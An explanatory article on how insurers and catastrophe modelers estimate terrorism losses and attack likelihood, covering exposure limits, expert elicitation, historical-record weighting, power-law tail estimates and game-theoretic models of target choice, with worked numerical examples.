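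A third option is to insure D in full and pay a reinsurer to cover the $12 million above the limit. If the reinsurer charges $300,000 a year, the insurer will want to recover that sum from D's owner. The insurer then changes its price without estimating the chance of an attack, though the reinsurer may have made its own estimate.

D is no more dangerous than an identical building two kilometers away, which the same insurer would cover in full. A rival insurer with no other customers on the street would also accept D. Guards at the door would not change either limit, because both assume that the attack has already happened. Such limits can therefore make one customer pay more than another for reasons unrelated to their security. The insurer also can't use them to judge whether its premiums are high enough, because calculating an average annual loss requires a yearly rate for each event.

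Insurers use scenarios because the likelihood of an attack is so hard to estimate, according to *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing* (Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, 2018). Organizations that oversee or rate insurers ask for similar figures. AIR's brochure mentions an attack scenario at Rockefeller Center prescribed by the Lloyd's insurance market, and a questionnaire in which the rating agency A.M. Best asks about concentrations above 10% and 20% of an insurer's surplus, the capital it holds beyond what it expects to pay out. An insurer can keep its concentrations below such levels by turning customers away. *TRIA After 2014* (Kunreuther, Michel-Kerjan and colleagues, 2014) warned that if Congress made insurers bear more of each terrorism loss, some might stop selling to some businesses to limit their exposure in any one city.

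### Modeled losses in four cities

For that 2014 study, RMS modeled three attacks in the business districts of four large cities. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther later published the results by city. The losses below cover property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation, whether or not the owners had insurance.

| City | Large truck bomb | Chemical attack | Nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
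| Chicago | $36.6 billion | $17.1 billion | $342.3 billion |
| Houston | $28.3 billion | $9.2 billion | $174.9 billion |
| Los Angeles | $26.5 billion | $11.8 billion | $233.2 billion |
| New York | $32.1 billion | $25.0 billion | $552.3 billion |

Houston's chemical loss figure is doubtful. The published property and workers' compensation losses add up to $12.2 billion, which doesn't match the published total, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The components of Houston's nuclear loss also differ from the total, but only by $1 billion.

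The estimated cost of a truck bomb is only 1.4 times as high in the costliest city as in the cheapest, and Chicago ranks above New York. For a nuclear attack, the ratio is more than three, and New York's cost is by far the highest. This is probably because a truck bomb's cost depends on the few blocks around its target, while a nuclear explosion would reach much of the business district. The truck-bomb figures are therefore weak evidence about the risk to a whole city, since choosing a different target within a city could have changed the ranking.

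Insurers would pay only part of these sums. The study assumed that half of commercial property had terrorism cover and that workers' compensation covered every worker. On those assumptions, the insured loss from the truck bomb ranges from $16.6 billion in Los Angeles to $23.4 billion in Chicago. Kunreuther and colleagues put the insured loss from September 11 at nearly $44 billion in 2014 dollars, almost twice the Chicago figure.

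Treasury's scenarios produce far smaller losses. Treasury has asked insurers for modeled losses every year since 2017, and the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the latest totals. Insurers reported about $1.5 billion for an attack in Newark, New Jersey, and about $1.6 billion in property and workers' compensation losses for one in Ashburn, Virginia. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) puts the insured loss from September 11 at about $60 billion in current dollars. The Treasury totals leave out small insurers and all uninsured losses, so they are not directly comparable with the Wharton figures. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that a scenario's result depends heavily on the location chosen for the attack.

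### Attacks too large for the method

Exposure limits work when the damage stays inside the circle. Damage from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack may spread much further, especially if wind carries a contaminant across a city. An insurer with $500 million of exposure in each of ten separate circles in Manhattan would satisfy Ulrich's first rule in every circle, yet one attack could put all $5 billion at risk.

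These losses are also much harder to bound. Meteorologists could set plausible bounds for Clark's simulated hurricanes, but the modeler of an unconventional attack has to decide how large an event to include. The largest nuclear explosion in AIR's model is ten times as powerful as the largest in RMS's, and Mitchell and Silke found it difficult to justify the sizes any of the firms had chosen. In the RMS white paper, the loss from a biological attack on Philadelphia is $44 billion or $216 billion, depending on the assumed amount of the agent.

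Much of the cost would depend on decisions made after the attack. RMS estimated that a radiological attack on New York would kill few people but cause $127 billion in losses, mainly because businesses would have to stay closed while crews cleaned the area to strict federal standards. If officials accepted a looser standard, the loss could fall by billions of dollars. Estimates can also vary widely for what looks like the same scenario. RMS's white paper gives $17 billion for a chemical attack on New York. The Wharton study, which also used RMS's model and was published within about a year of the white paper, gives $25 billion for a release of the same size.

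Around 2013, American property and liability insurers held a combined surplus, or capital, of about $600 billion, and RMS wrote that some of its simulated attacks would cause insured losses close to that amount. The Federal Insurance Office cites a later RMS maximum of $625 billion, but comparing this with the earlier surplus doesn't show that such an attack would exceed the industry's capital today.

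Insurers could become insolvent long before losses reached that level, because much of the industry's capital belongs to companies that would bear little of the loss. *Options Facing Congress in Renewing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2014) lists the surpluses of the 30 insurers that sold the most commercial cover of the kinds eligible for the federal backstop. These total about $393 billion. Berkshire Hathaway and State Farm held 44% of that but collected less than 5% of the group's premiums for such cover. The other 28 insurers held about $221 billion, which also had to cover claims from fires, storms and lawsuits.

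Property insurers usually exclude unconventional attacks, but workers' compensation insurers can't. In the New York nuclear scenario, workers' compensation accounts for $160 billion of the loss, more than three and a half times the total insured loss from September 11 in 2014 dollars. The $160 billion doesn't include the long-term health effects of fallout. An insurer can reduce this exposure only by covering fewer workers in the same city or by finding a reinsurer willing to share it. Employers it turns away may have to use their state's insurer of last resort, which usually charges relatively high premiums, according to the Federal Insurance Office.

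## Attack likelihood from expert judgment and past attacks

Modeling firms have based the yearly rates of their simulated attacks on the judgment of counterterrorism experts, records of past attacks and, in RMS's model, partly on game theory. All the commercial models combine expert judgment with historical data, though AIR's relies mainly on experts and Guy Carpenter's Sunstone mainly on past attacks.

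### AIR's panel

AIR released its model in September 2002. Jack Seaquist, who managed it, said in PropertyCasualty360's *Meeting Terror Risk Modeling Challenge* that the firm had to estimate the number of attacks per year, the type of target, the weapon and the specific target. Past attacks were few and might not represent the current threat, so AIR consulted former FBI, CIA and Defense Department officials. One was Buck Revell, who had been responsible for counterterrorism at the FBI (AIR Worldwide, 2002). By 2006 the panel had five members with a combined 150 years of experience in assessing threats, according to Churney (2006) in *Perspectives on Terrorism Modelling*.

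The panel used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed at the start of the Cold War. Each expert gives estimates and reasons separately. The organizers then show everyone the group's answers, and the experts may revise their own. After several rounds, the organizers combine any estimates that still differ. Seaquist told Insurance Journal that AIR kept the feedback anonymous (*New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk*, 2003). Anonymity presumably made it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Catastrophe modelers already knew the method, because engineers had used it to set the damage functions in the first earthquake models.

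The experts judged each terrorist group separately, considering its aims, money, skills, access to weapons, past attacks, the locations of its supporters and its likely reaction to security measures. From this they estimated how often the group would attack, and how its attacks would divide among types of target, weapons and places. They also broke plots into steps. As Mitchell and Silke describe it, the experts rated each step by the resources, skill and time it would take and by its probability of success. They used these ratings to estimate the overall chance that an attack would succeed if the group attempted it.

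To apply these broad estimates to single buildings, AIR sorted 274 metropolitan areas into five tiers of threat and compiled a database of about 300,000 possible targets. Within each type of target and place, it divided the likelihood of attack among individual buildings according to their "trophy value" (Seaquist 2002, *AIR Terrorism Loss Estimation Model*). About 100 sites across the country count as trophy targets, which have a much higher chance of attack because they are crowded or symbolic.

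The invented figures below follow one type of group and one weapon, a truck bomb, down to a single building.

| Step | Estimate | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Plots begun per year | 0.5 | |
| Chance that a plot succeeds: recruiting (0.6) × explosives (0.3) × working bomb (0.5) × avoiding arrest (0.4) | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Share of attacks aimed at New York | 40% | 0.0072 |
| Share of those aimed at prominent buildings | 25% | 0.0018 |
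| Share of those aimed at one trophy building | 10% | 0.00018 |

The last share assumes five trophy buildings with a weight of 20 each and 100 ordinary buildings with a weight of 1 each. An attack on this trophy building would succeed about once in 5,600 years, and an attack on a given ordinary building about once in 111,000 years.

Errors multiply along such a chain. If the experts put each of the four success probabilities 20% too high, the final rate is slightly more than double the true one. The last step also affects how prices differ between buildings. If the model divides the risk among buildings of the same type by trophy value alone, hiring guards doesn't lower a building's modeled chance of attack.

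AIR uses the rates to generate a catalog of 500,000 simulated years. According to AIR Worldwide, the catalog contains more than a million attacks, or over two a year on average, and the smallest bomb on the company's list is equivalent to a quarter of a ton of TNT. That seems like a lot for a country that, as Chia (2016) noted in an article for AIR, had not had an attack like Oklahoma City or September 11 in recent years. Coordinated plots may explain part of the difference between the simulated and actual numbers, if the catalog counts each of their bombs as a separate attack.

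### Scoring experts on known answers

Agreement among experts is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose five panelists first estimate the rate of truck bombings at 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2 a year, then see one another's answers and all settle between 0.02 and 0.05. The highest estimate has gone from 20 times the lowest to at most two and a half times. The panelists may have converged partly because of good arguments and partly out of deference to the majority. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn that methods that depend on group interaction, among which they include Delphi, can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics.

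Roger Cooke's method, which he and his colleagues proposed in 1988, tests the experts before combining their answers. Alongside the questions of interest, the organizers ask calibration questions from the same field whose answers they already know or will soon learn. In one study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200, and the average of the experts' best estimates was 533.

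For every question, each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect about one true value to fall outside the ranges. The chance of three or more falling outside is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%. This probability is the expert's score for statistical accuracy. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges, because a range wide enough to be almost sure of containing the true value may be useless. The organizers multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and anyone whose accuracy score is below a cutoff gets no weight. Accuracy scores often differ between experts by factors of hundreds or more, while information scores differ by a factor of about three, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy.

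Most experts do badly on this test. In 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, according to *Expert Elicitation*. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They calculated weights from some of the questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting experts by their scores worked better than weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies. They then shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that chance could not explain the differences between good and bad experts. Cooke is evaluating his own method, but the margin is large and he has published the data.

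AIR's public accounts of its panel, from 2002 to 2021, mention no calibration questions, so the firm probably didn't score its experts. It cited their careers instead. Colson and Cooke object to this practice of asking for trust based on experts' credentials rather than their record of accurate predictions.

The organizers of a terrorism panel could have scored its members by asking how many car bombs had exploded in a given country the year before, or what share of known plots the police had stopped. Such questions would have exposed overconfident panelists, but they would have been less useful for finding someone who knew the rate of attacks on the scale of September 11, because skill at judging common attacks may not carry over to very rare ones. Colson and Cooke also note that there may be no predictive expertise to find when an outcome depends heavily on human behavior.

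Adding experts would not help much if they hold the same beliefs. AIR's panelists had worked in a few agencies of one government and had probably read much of the same intelligence. If their errors were independent and of similar size, averaging five estimates would cut the typical error by 55%. If the correlation between any two experts' errors were 0.8, averaging five estimates would cut it by only 8%, and averaging a hundred would cut it by only 10%.

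AIR offers some evidence in the panel's favor. In *Assessing Terrorism Risk Ten Years After 9/11*, Seaquist (2011) cited an analysis of 32 terrorism cases against the United States since the attacks, about 60% of which involved explosives and another 30% small arms. He wrote that the panel's relative frequencies for weapons, targets and locations had been "in good agreement with actual experience". This gives some support to how the model divides risk among customers, but not to its total number of attacks, which determines the price level. The test was also imperfect, because the panel had considered the same analysis when it revised the model that year, according to Claims Journal's *AIR Worldwide Updates Terrorism Model for the U.S.* (2011), and because shootings, a large part of the small-arms cases, were not in the model as of 2016.

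The 2011 revision lowered the estimated frequency of attacks because al-Qaeda had lost leaders and freedom of movement. The 2016 revision increased it after the rise of the Islamic State. Both changes were reasonable responses to the news, but there had been too few large attacks in the United States to tell whether either made the estimate more accurate.

### Sunstone's weighted record

Sunstone's modelers start from the Global Terrorism Database, a worldwide list of attacks. They divide the world into eight zones and, within each zone, count past attacks for every combination of about 40 types of attack and 40 types of target. They give an attack from the past five years a weight of 65%, one between five and ten years old 25%, one between ten and 25 years old 8%, and anything older 2%.

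Mitchell and Silke give the example of a zone with two small bombings of police stations on record, one in 2018 and one in 1990. The raw frequency for that combination is 0.65 + 0.02 = 0.67. The modelers divide this by the zone's total for all combinations, then multiply the resulting share by an overall number of attacks based on the zone's previous year.

To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose that the raw frequencies in the zone add up to 67 and that the zone had 300 attacks last year. Small bombings of police stations then get 1% of those attacks, or three a year. Analysts may raise or lower this figure by up to 20% for changes in the threat, which keeps it between 2.4 and 3.6. If the zone has 20,000 equally important police stations, three attacks a year means that each station is attacked about once every 6,700 years.

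An outsider with the same database and list of targets could reproduce most of this calculation, but not a Delphi panel's estimates. The cap also stops an analyst from doubling a rate after one alarming news report. But the weights are judgments too, and they create odd jumps in the frequency. When the 2018 bombing passed its fifth anniversary, the raw frequency in the example fell from 0.67 to 0.27, although police stations had not become any safer. The attacks of September 11 passed their 25th anniversary in September 2026, so if Guy Carpenter still uses these weights, those attacks now count for a quarter of what they did in August.

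The cap works poorly for new kinds of attack. If a combination has never occurred in a zone, its raw frequency is zero, and raising it by 20% leaves it at zero. Sunstone nevertheless includes nuclear attacks, which no terrorist has ever carried out, so some of its rates must come from another source. Even for attacks that have occurred, analysts who learn that a group has acquired much larger bombs can raise the rate by only 20% until explosions start to appear in the record.

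Sunstone is also a poor guide to how risk differs between places. It treats North America and Australasia as a single zone, where areas differ only in the number and importance of their listed targets. A large railway station in Washington would therefore have the same attack rate as an equally important one in Sydney. Because the model divides all of a zone's attacks among its listed targets, adding thousands of village police stations to the database would lower the modeled risk to city police stations.

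The record's most serious gap is that it omits foiled plots. Suppose terrorists in some country begin 20 plots a year and the police stop 18, leaving two attacks. If the police stop only 16 the next year, attacks double to four although the terrorists are no more active. Someone using the database would see the increase but couldn't tell whether the terrorists or the police had changed.

Insurers pay only for attacks that happen, but leaving out foiled plots could still distort estimates of attack likelihood, because the share of plots that police stop probably varies between countries and over time. That share may be highest for the large, complicated plots that insurers fear most. Including foiled plots would also give a bigger sample. A country with one successful truck bombing in 20 years may have had a dozen attempts, which would give a better estimate of how often terrorists try. AIR's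 experts could take some foiled plots into account, but Mitchell and Silke point out that without access to secret intelligence in every country, nobody knows how many there were.

### Estimating the chance of another 9/11

Sunstone's counts are most useful for attacks that happen often. To estimate the likelihood of an attack as large as September 11, a statistician can measure how quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier, then extrapolate. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did this with 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007.

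They began with a power law, in which the frequency of attacks is inversely proportional to the number of deaths raised to a fixed power. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the exponent was about 2.4. The chance of an attack killing at least *x* people is therefore proportional to *x*^(−1.4), so an attack is about 25 times less likely to kill at least 1,000 people than at least 100. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve.

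Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people, from the data to avoid assuming what they wanted to test. They drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a power law to each, and calculated the chance that a record of that length would include at least one attack as deadly as New York's. They repeated this with two other curves, and with a power law for which they estimated the start of the tail separately in each sample.

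| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance that a deadly attack kills at least 2,749 | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, start of tail re-estimated | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, tail starts at 10 deaths | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6% to 17% |

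The third column is calculated from the second. For example, if each attack has a 1 in 37,000 chance of reaching the scale of September 11, the chance that at least one of 13,274 attacks does so is 1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274, or about 30%. Clauset and Woodard concluded that an attack on that scale was not a statistical outlier. All four estimates support that conclusion, as does a version that used only data from before 1999.

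For an insurer, the differences between the estimates matter more. An event with a 6% chance in 40 years happens about once in 600 years, while one with a 67% chance happens about once in 36. The event therefore adds 17 times as much to the average annual loss under the highest estimate as under the lowest.

The range is wide because the shape of the tail depends on very few attacks. With the New York attack excluded, the deadliest in the data was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500 people. The three types of curve fit the recorded attacks about equally well and diverge mostly beyond Sinjar, where there are no other attacks to test them against. The power law's exponent is also uncertain. Clauset and Woodard estimate it at 2.4, plus or minus 0.1, and lowering the exponent from 2.5 to 2.3 triples the estimated share of attacks with ten or more deaths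 that are at least as deadly as the one in New York.

In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, their reply to critics, Clauset and Woodard (2013) argued for giving the power law some priority because it was the only one of these curves with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. They accepted that the explanation was still disputed, and that statistics offers no clear way to choose between models that fit equally well but give conflicting answers.

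Forecasts also depend on the number of future attacks, which is unknown. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack on that scale at 4% to 12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, 19% to 46% if there were 2,000, and 64% to 94% if there were 10,000. No such attack occurred, but this barely tests the middle forecast, because a decade without one was the more likely outcome under all three curves. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, saw a more general problem in predicting rare events from history alone.

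An insurer would also have to convert deaths into dollar losses, and the two are only loosely related. The Irish Republican Army's 1992 bomb near London's Baltic Exchange killed three people and caused damage that Mitchell and Silke estimate at around £800 million. The attack would fall below the ten-death threshold and so have no effect on the fitted tail. The Sinjar bombing, which anchors that tail, probably cost insurers almost nothing.

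Clauset and Woodard's estimate is for the whole world, and they doubted that anyone could make accurate estimates for single countries. They also assumed that the process behind the attacks stays the same over time. Their data reflect government efforts to prevent attacks between 1968 and 2007, so the estimate holds only if prevention remains about as effective as it was then. After 2001, governments and building owners spent heavily on security, and neither the fitted curve nor Sunstone's counts can predict which targets terrorists would choose in response.

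## Attack likelihood from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Modelers turned to it after 2001 because terrorists, unlike storms, respond to defenses, as John Major of Guy Carpenter told Insurance Journal in March 2002. If modelers know attackers' goals and capabilities, they can use game theory to estimate where attackers will strike after security changes.

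### Two sites and one attacker

Suppose a terrorist group can attack one of two sites, which it values at 100 and 40, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of success. The group expects to gain 50 from attacking the first site and 20 from attacking the second, so it attacks the first. If guards and barriers cut the chance of success at the first site to 20%, the group expects to gain 20 from either. If the first site is protected any further, the group attacks the second instead.

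Security at the first site has cut the expected damage from 50 to 20, but more security there cannot reduce it further, because the group can always attack the second site. The second site's owner has done nothing and now faces an attack that would otherwise have been aimed at the first. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, include this displacement among the ways one target's precautions can harm others.

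In practice, nobody outside the group knows exactly how much it values each site. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who is unsure of the attacker's preferences and an attacker who observes the defenses before choosing a target. To adapt the example, suppose the defender would lose 100 from a successful attack on the first site and 40 from one on the second, but knows only that the group values the first site between one and four times as highly as the second. Every ratio in that range is equally likely, and attacks on the second site still succeed half the time.

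| Chance that an attack on the first site succeeds | Chance that the group picks the first site | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50.0 |
| 25% | 67% | 23.3 |
| 20% | 50% | 20.0 |
| 16% | 29% | 18.8 |
| 12.5% | 0% | 20.0 |

Attacks now shift gradually between sites instead of all at once. The defender does best when attacks on the first site succeed about 16% of the time. Lowering that rate further does harm even if the extra security is free, because it drives attacks toward a site where half of them succeed. Bier found that every site in her model can be overprotected in this way. She also found that a single defender in charge of all sites does better than separate owners who each protect their own.

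The harm can be much greater if the defender and the attacker value the sites differently. Suppose the group still values them at 100 and 40, because the first is famous, but an insurer would lose $50 million at the first and $300 million at the second. Before hardening, an attack costs the insurer $25 million on average. Once hardening cuts the success rate at the first site below 20%, the group switches to the second, and the average cost rises to $150 million.

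The best evidence of displacement concerns embassies. After terrorists bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, the American government allocated several hundred million dollars to strengthening its embassies and moved some that were too exposed. In November 2003, terrorists bombed the British consulate in Istanbul and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC. Gordon Woo, a mathematician at RMS, reports in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005) that they had also scouted the American mission there, but its security deterred them. Woo also interprets the Madrid train bombings of 2004 as displacement, but that case is weaker because he offers no sign that the bombers had first considered a better-protected target.

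None of this evidence shows how readily terrorists would switch between two office towers on the same American street, which is what a property insurer most needs to know. Displacement could even help insurers. Woo expected stricter security at commercial buildings to push attacks toward public transport, which would leave private insurers with less of the loss.

### Major's model and the spread of defenses

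Terrorists choose the size of an attack as well as its target, and a defender usually has many sites to protect. *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* (Major, 2002) applied game theory and search theory, drawn from wartime operations research, to this problem. In its model, both sides divide limited resources among targets of different value. The damage depends on whether the defender detects an attack and on whether an undetected attack succeeds.

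The formulas below are invented, but they combine the same elements. *V* is the value of a target, *A* is the resources the attacker commits to it, and *D* is the amount the defender spends protecting it.

chance that the attack escapes detection = e^(−*A* × *D*)

chance that an undetected attack succeeds = *A* / (*A* + 1)

expected damage = *V* × e^(−*A* × *D*) × *A* / (*A* + 1)

A larger attack does more damage if it goes unnoticed, but it is more likely to be noticed. Against a defense of 0.5, the attacker does best by committing 1 unit, which gives a 30% chance of success. Against a defense of 2, the best choice is about 0.37 units, and the chance of success falls to 13%. Stronger defenses therefore make attacks both smaller and less likely to succeed.

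The defender now divides a fixed budget between the sites worth 100 and 40 so that the attacker's best option does as little damage as possible.

| Total budget | Spent on first site | Spent on second site | Expected damage | Chance that the attacker picks the first site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 30 | 87% |
| 2.44 | 2.00 | 0.44 | 13 | 75% |

A defender with a small budget spends all of it on the more valuable site. Once the expected damage there has fallen to 40, the defender has to protect both sites and keep them equally attractive to the attacker, so the second site's share of the budget grows. The attacker has to be unpredictable, because if it always struck the first site, the defender would move everything there and leave the second one open. At the percentages in the last column, the defender gains nothing by moving resources between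 the sites. These percentages come entirely from the formulas, without any count of past attacks, and different formulas for detection or success would change them.

In many earlier game-theoretic models, the best strategy for defenders was to concentrate everything on one target or a few. Bier credited Major and Woo with the more realistic advice to spread defenses, but she objected to the assumption behind it, that attackers know "the marginal effectiveness of defense" at each target (how much an extra unit of protection would help) but not which protections are in place. Attackers can often see the protections, and even defenders may not know how much an extra unit would help.

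Bier also criticized Major's assumption that attackers and defenders place the same value on each target. The Statue of Liberty attracts terrorists because people around the world recognize it, not because its loss would cost the economy much. Insurers record a building's insured value but not how well known it is in the Middle East.

Major's model also leaves out the yearly number of attacks. Kardes and Hall (2005), in *Survey of Literature on Strategic Decision Making in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out that its distribution of losses assumes that somebody attempts an attack, so an insurer would need a separate estimate of frequency to set a price.

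Powers and Shen (2009), in *Colonel Blotto in the War on Terror*, later extended the model to study frequency. In a Colonel Blotto game, two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. Powers and Shen found that terrorists and defenders would both allocate forces in proportion to the square root of each target's physical volume. A building with nine times its neighbor's volume would attract three times the forces from each side. Forces would be spread much more evenly than if they were proportional to volume, so an insurer using this distribution would charge smaller buildings relatively more.

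### Woo's relative likelihoods

Woo created RMS's first terrorism model, which the firm launched in September 2002. RMS consulted specialists from the RAND Corporation, the defense publisher Jane's and the University of St Andrews, and questioned senior US officials, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model* (2002). The game-theory model therefore started from expert judgment, as AIR's estimates did.

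Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* describes how to turn that judgment into probabilities. Experts first group cities into tiers by their appeal to al-Qaeda, and do the same for types of target, such as skyscrapers, bridges and nuclear plants. Woo assumed that each step down either ranking divides the appeal by a constant factor.

He next assumed that al-Qaeda randomizes its choice of target so that changes in defense can't spoil its plans. The chance of choosing a target is then inversely proportional to its appeal multiplied by the benefit of an extra unit of defense there, much as in the last column of the table above. Finally, he assumed that this benefit is smaller at more appealing targets, which already have several layers of protection, and made it proportional to appeal^(−λ), where λ is a positive number. Together, these assumptions give

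likelihood ∝ appeal^(λ − 1)

or, in terms of the rankings,

log(likelihood) = *a* − *b*₁*C* − *b*₂*T*

where *C* is the city's tier, *T* is the target's class, and *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are constants. Woo compared this to the Gutenberg-Richter relation in seismology, a similarly simple formula for how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get stronger.

The relative likelihood of attack on different targets depends heavily on λ. If λ is 2, likelihood is proportional to appeal. If it is 1.5, a target with four times the appeal is only twice as likely to be attacked. At 1, all targets are equally likely, and below 1 the least appealing targets are the most likely. Woo's argument requires only that λ be positive, so it allows all of these cases. He absorbed λ into *b*₁ and *b*₂ and proposed to estimate them from past attacks, with expert judgment where data were sparse. Other modelers use the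 same two sources for their numbers, so game theory determines only the form of Woo's equation.

In the invented example below, each city tier is a third as likely to be attacked as the tier above it, and each class of target half as likely as the class above it.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City tier 1 | 39.6% | 19.8% | 9.9% | 69.2% |
| City tier 2 | 13.2% | 6.6% | 3.3% | 23.1% |
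| City tier 3 | 4.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 7.7% |

To find an event's yearly rate, a modeler multiplies the percentage for its target class and city tier by the weapon's relative likelihood and by the number of successful attacks per year. Woo expected terrorists to prefer weapons that are easy to obtain or make, partly because complex ones involve more people who could give the plot away. If there are 0.2 successful attacks a year and 30% use truck bombs, a truck bomb hits a class 1 target in a tier 1 city at a rate of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.396, or about 0.024 a year, which is once in 42 years. If that category contains 50 equally attractive buildings, each is hit by a truck bomb about once in 2,100 years.

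If each city tier were half as likely to be attacked as the one above it, instead of a third, tier 3's share would rise from 7.7% to 14.3%. Expected losses in those cities would almost double, with no change in the number of attacks nationwide. Small disagreements about the constants can therefore greatly change what customers outside the biggest cities pay.

In its white paper, RMS reported that five urban areas accounted for more than 75% of the expected yearly loss from terrorism in the United States. New York had 41%, Chicago 15%, Los Angeles 8%, San Francisco 7% and Washington 5%.

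Expensive buildings explain only part of this pattern. New York's expected loss was about five times that of Los Angeles. But in the scenarios RMS modeled for the Wharton study at about the same time, a truck bomb in New York caused only 1.2 times the loss of one in Los Angeles, a chemical attack 2.1 times and a nuclear attack 2.4 times. If those scenarios are typical, RMS must also have considered attacks on New York roughly two to four times as likely. That judgment about what terrorists want affects the relative prices of cover in the two cities as much as the buildings do.

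### Plots attempted and plots stopped

RMS estimates the number of successful attacks from the number of plots and the share that the authorities fail to stop. If there are ten plots a year and the authorities stop 95% of them, there are 0.5 successful attacks a year. If they stop 98%, there are 0.2. This increase of three percentage points reduces successful attacks by 60%, the same reduction as if the number of plots fell from ten to four.

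RMS counts plots using court convictions, and found 30 major plots in the United States that led to terrorism convictions in the decade after September 11. It assumes that plots involving more people are more likely to be stopped, because each person has friends and relatives and may use a monitored phone. RMS estimates that a plot with ten members has a 5% chance of escaping detection, according to the magazine CFO.

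We can make rough estimates for plots of other sizes if we assume that every member is equally and independently likely to give the plot away. If a plot with ten members has a 5% chance of escaping detection, each member has a 26% chance of giving it away. A lone attacker would then escape detection 74% of the time, a pair 55% of the time, and a group of 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, about once in 300 attempts. RMS may well use a different curve, and members are not always independent. As RMS notes, the two men who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 were brothers, so only one family could have alerted the police.

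RMS cites an instruction from Osama bin Laden that plots against the United States should involve no more than ten people. The instruction supports the idea that larger plots are riskier for terrorists, but it doesn't show whether ten people have a 5% or a 15% chance of escaping notice.

*Michael R. Powers on Terrorism Forecasting* separates the chance that an attack goes undetected from the chance that it then succeeds, because even an undetected plot may fail. Before the Boston bombing, RMS counted only three major plotters in the United States since September 11 whom the authorities had not stopped in advance. Their bombs, hidden in a shoe, in underwear and in a car in Times Square, all failed.

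### Whether the rate of attacks is steadier than that of hurricanes

Woo and RMS argue that counterterrorism makes attacks more regular than natural disasters. After a major attack, a government can tighten borders, detain suspects and pay for more guards to help prevent another. It has no such control over hurricanes, four of which hit Florida in 2004. RMS concluded that the yearly frequency of attacks on the United States is "quite narrowly bounded", and that yearly losses from conventional weapons are less volatile than losses from natural hazards.

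Woo illustrated the idea with a model in which security switches between relaxed and strict. Major attacks succeed only while security is relaxed, at a yearly rate *U*, and each success triggers strict security. Security then relaxes at a yearly rate *V*. The long-run average number of successful attacks per year is *UV* / (*U* + *V*).

Suppose that *U* is 0.5 and *V* is 0.25. On average, a successful attack then comes after two years of relaxed security and is followed by four years of strict security, so there is one attack every six years. If terrorists became twice as effective and needed only one year, there would be one attack every five years. The government's response thus limits how much the frequency of attacks can rise when terrorists become more capable.

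Clusters of attacks are also less common in Woo's model than they would be if attacks were independent. If independent attacks occurred once every six years on average, the chance of two or more in the same year would be 1.2%. In Woo's model, it is about 0.3%. Mooney (2002), in *Insurers Can Recalculate Terrorism Risk*, similarly argued that attacks on separate buildings are negatively correlated. He acknowledged that September 11 seemed to contradict this, because terrorists hit New York and Washington on the same morning, but said the negative correlation might start at three or four buildings.

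Fewer clusters do not make yearly losses much steadier, though. When attacks are this rare, most of the volatility comes from whether an attack happens. If every attack in the example costs the same, the government's response lowers the standard deviation of yearly losses by only about 7%. In RMS's own white paper, the standard deviation of modeled terrorism losses is almost six times their average. RMS's claim about volatility covers only conventional weapons, so this figure doesn't contradict it, but an insurer that also covers workers against nuclear and biological attacks can't leave those weapons out.

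Even a steady attack rate can be hard to estimate. If the three unstopped plotters are among the 30 plots that ended in convictions, the authorities missed 10%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from 2% to 27%, and the top of that range implies more than 12 times as many undetected attacks as the bottom. By comparison, Clark's 113 recorded hurricane landfalls gave the national rate a standard error of about 10%. RMS argued that its modeled frequency agreed closely with a count that included near misses, but the white paper doesn't give either number.

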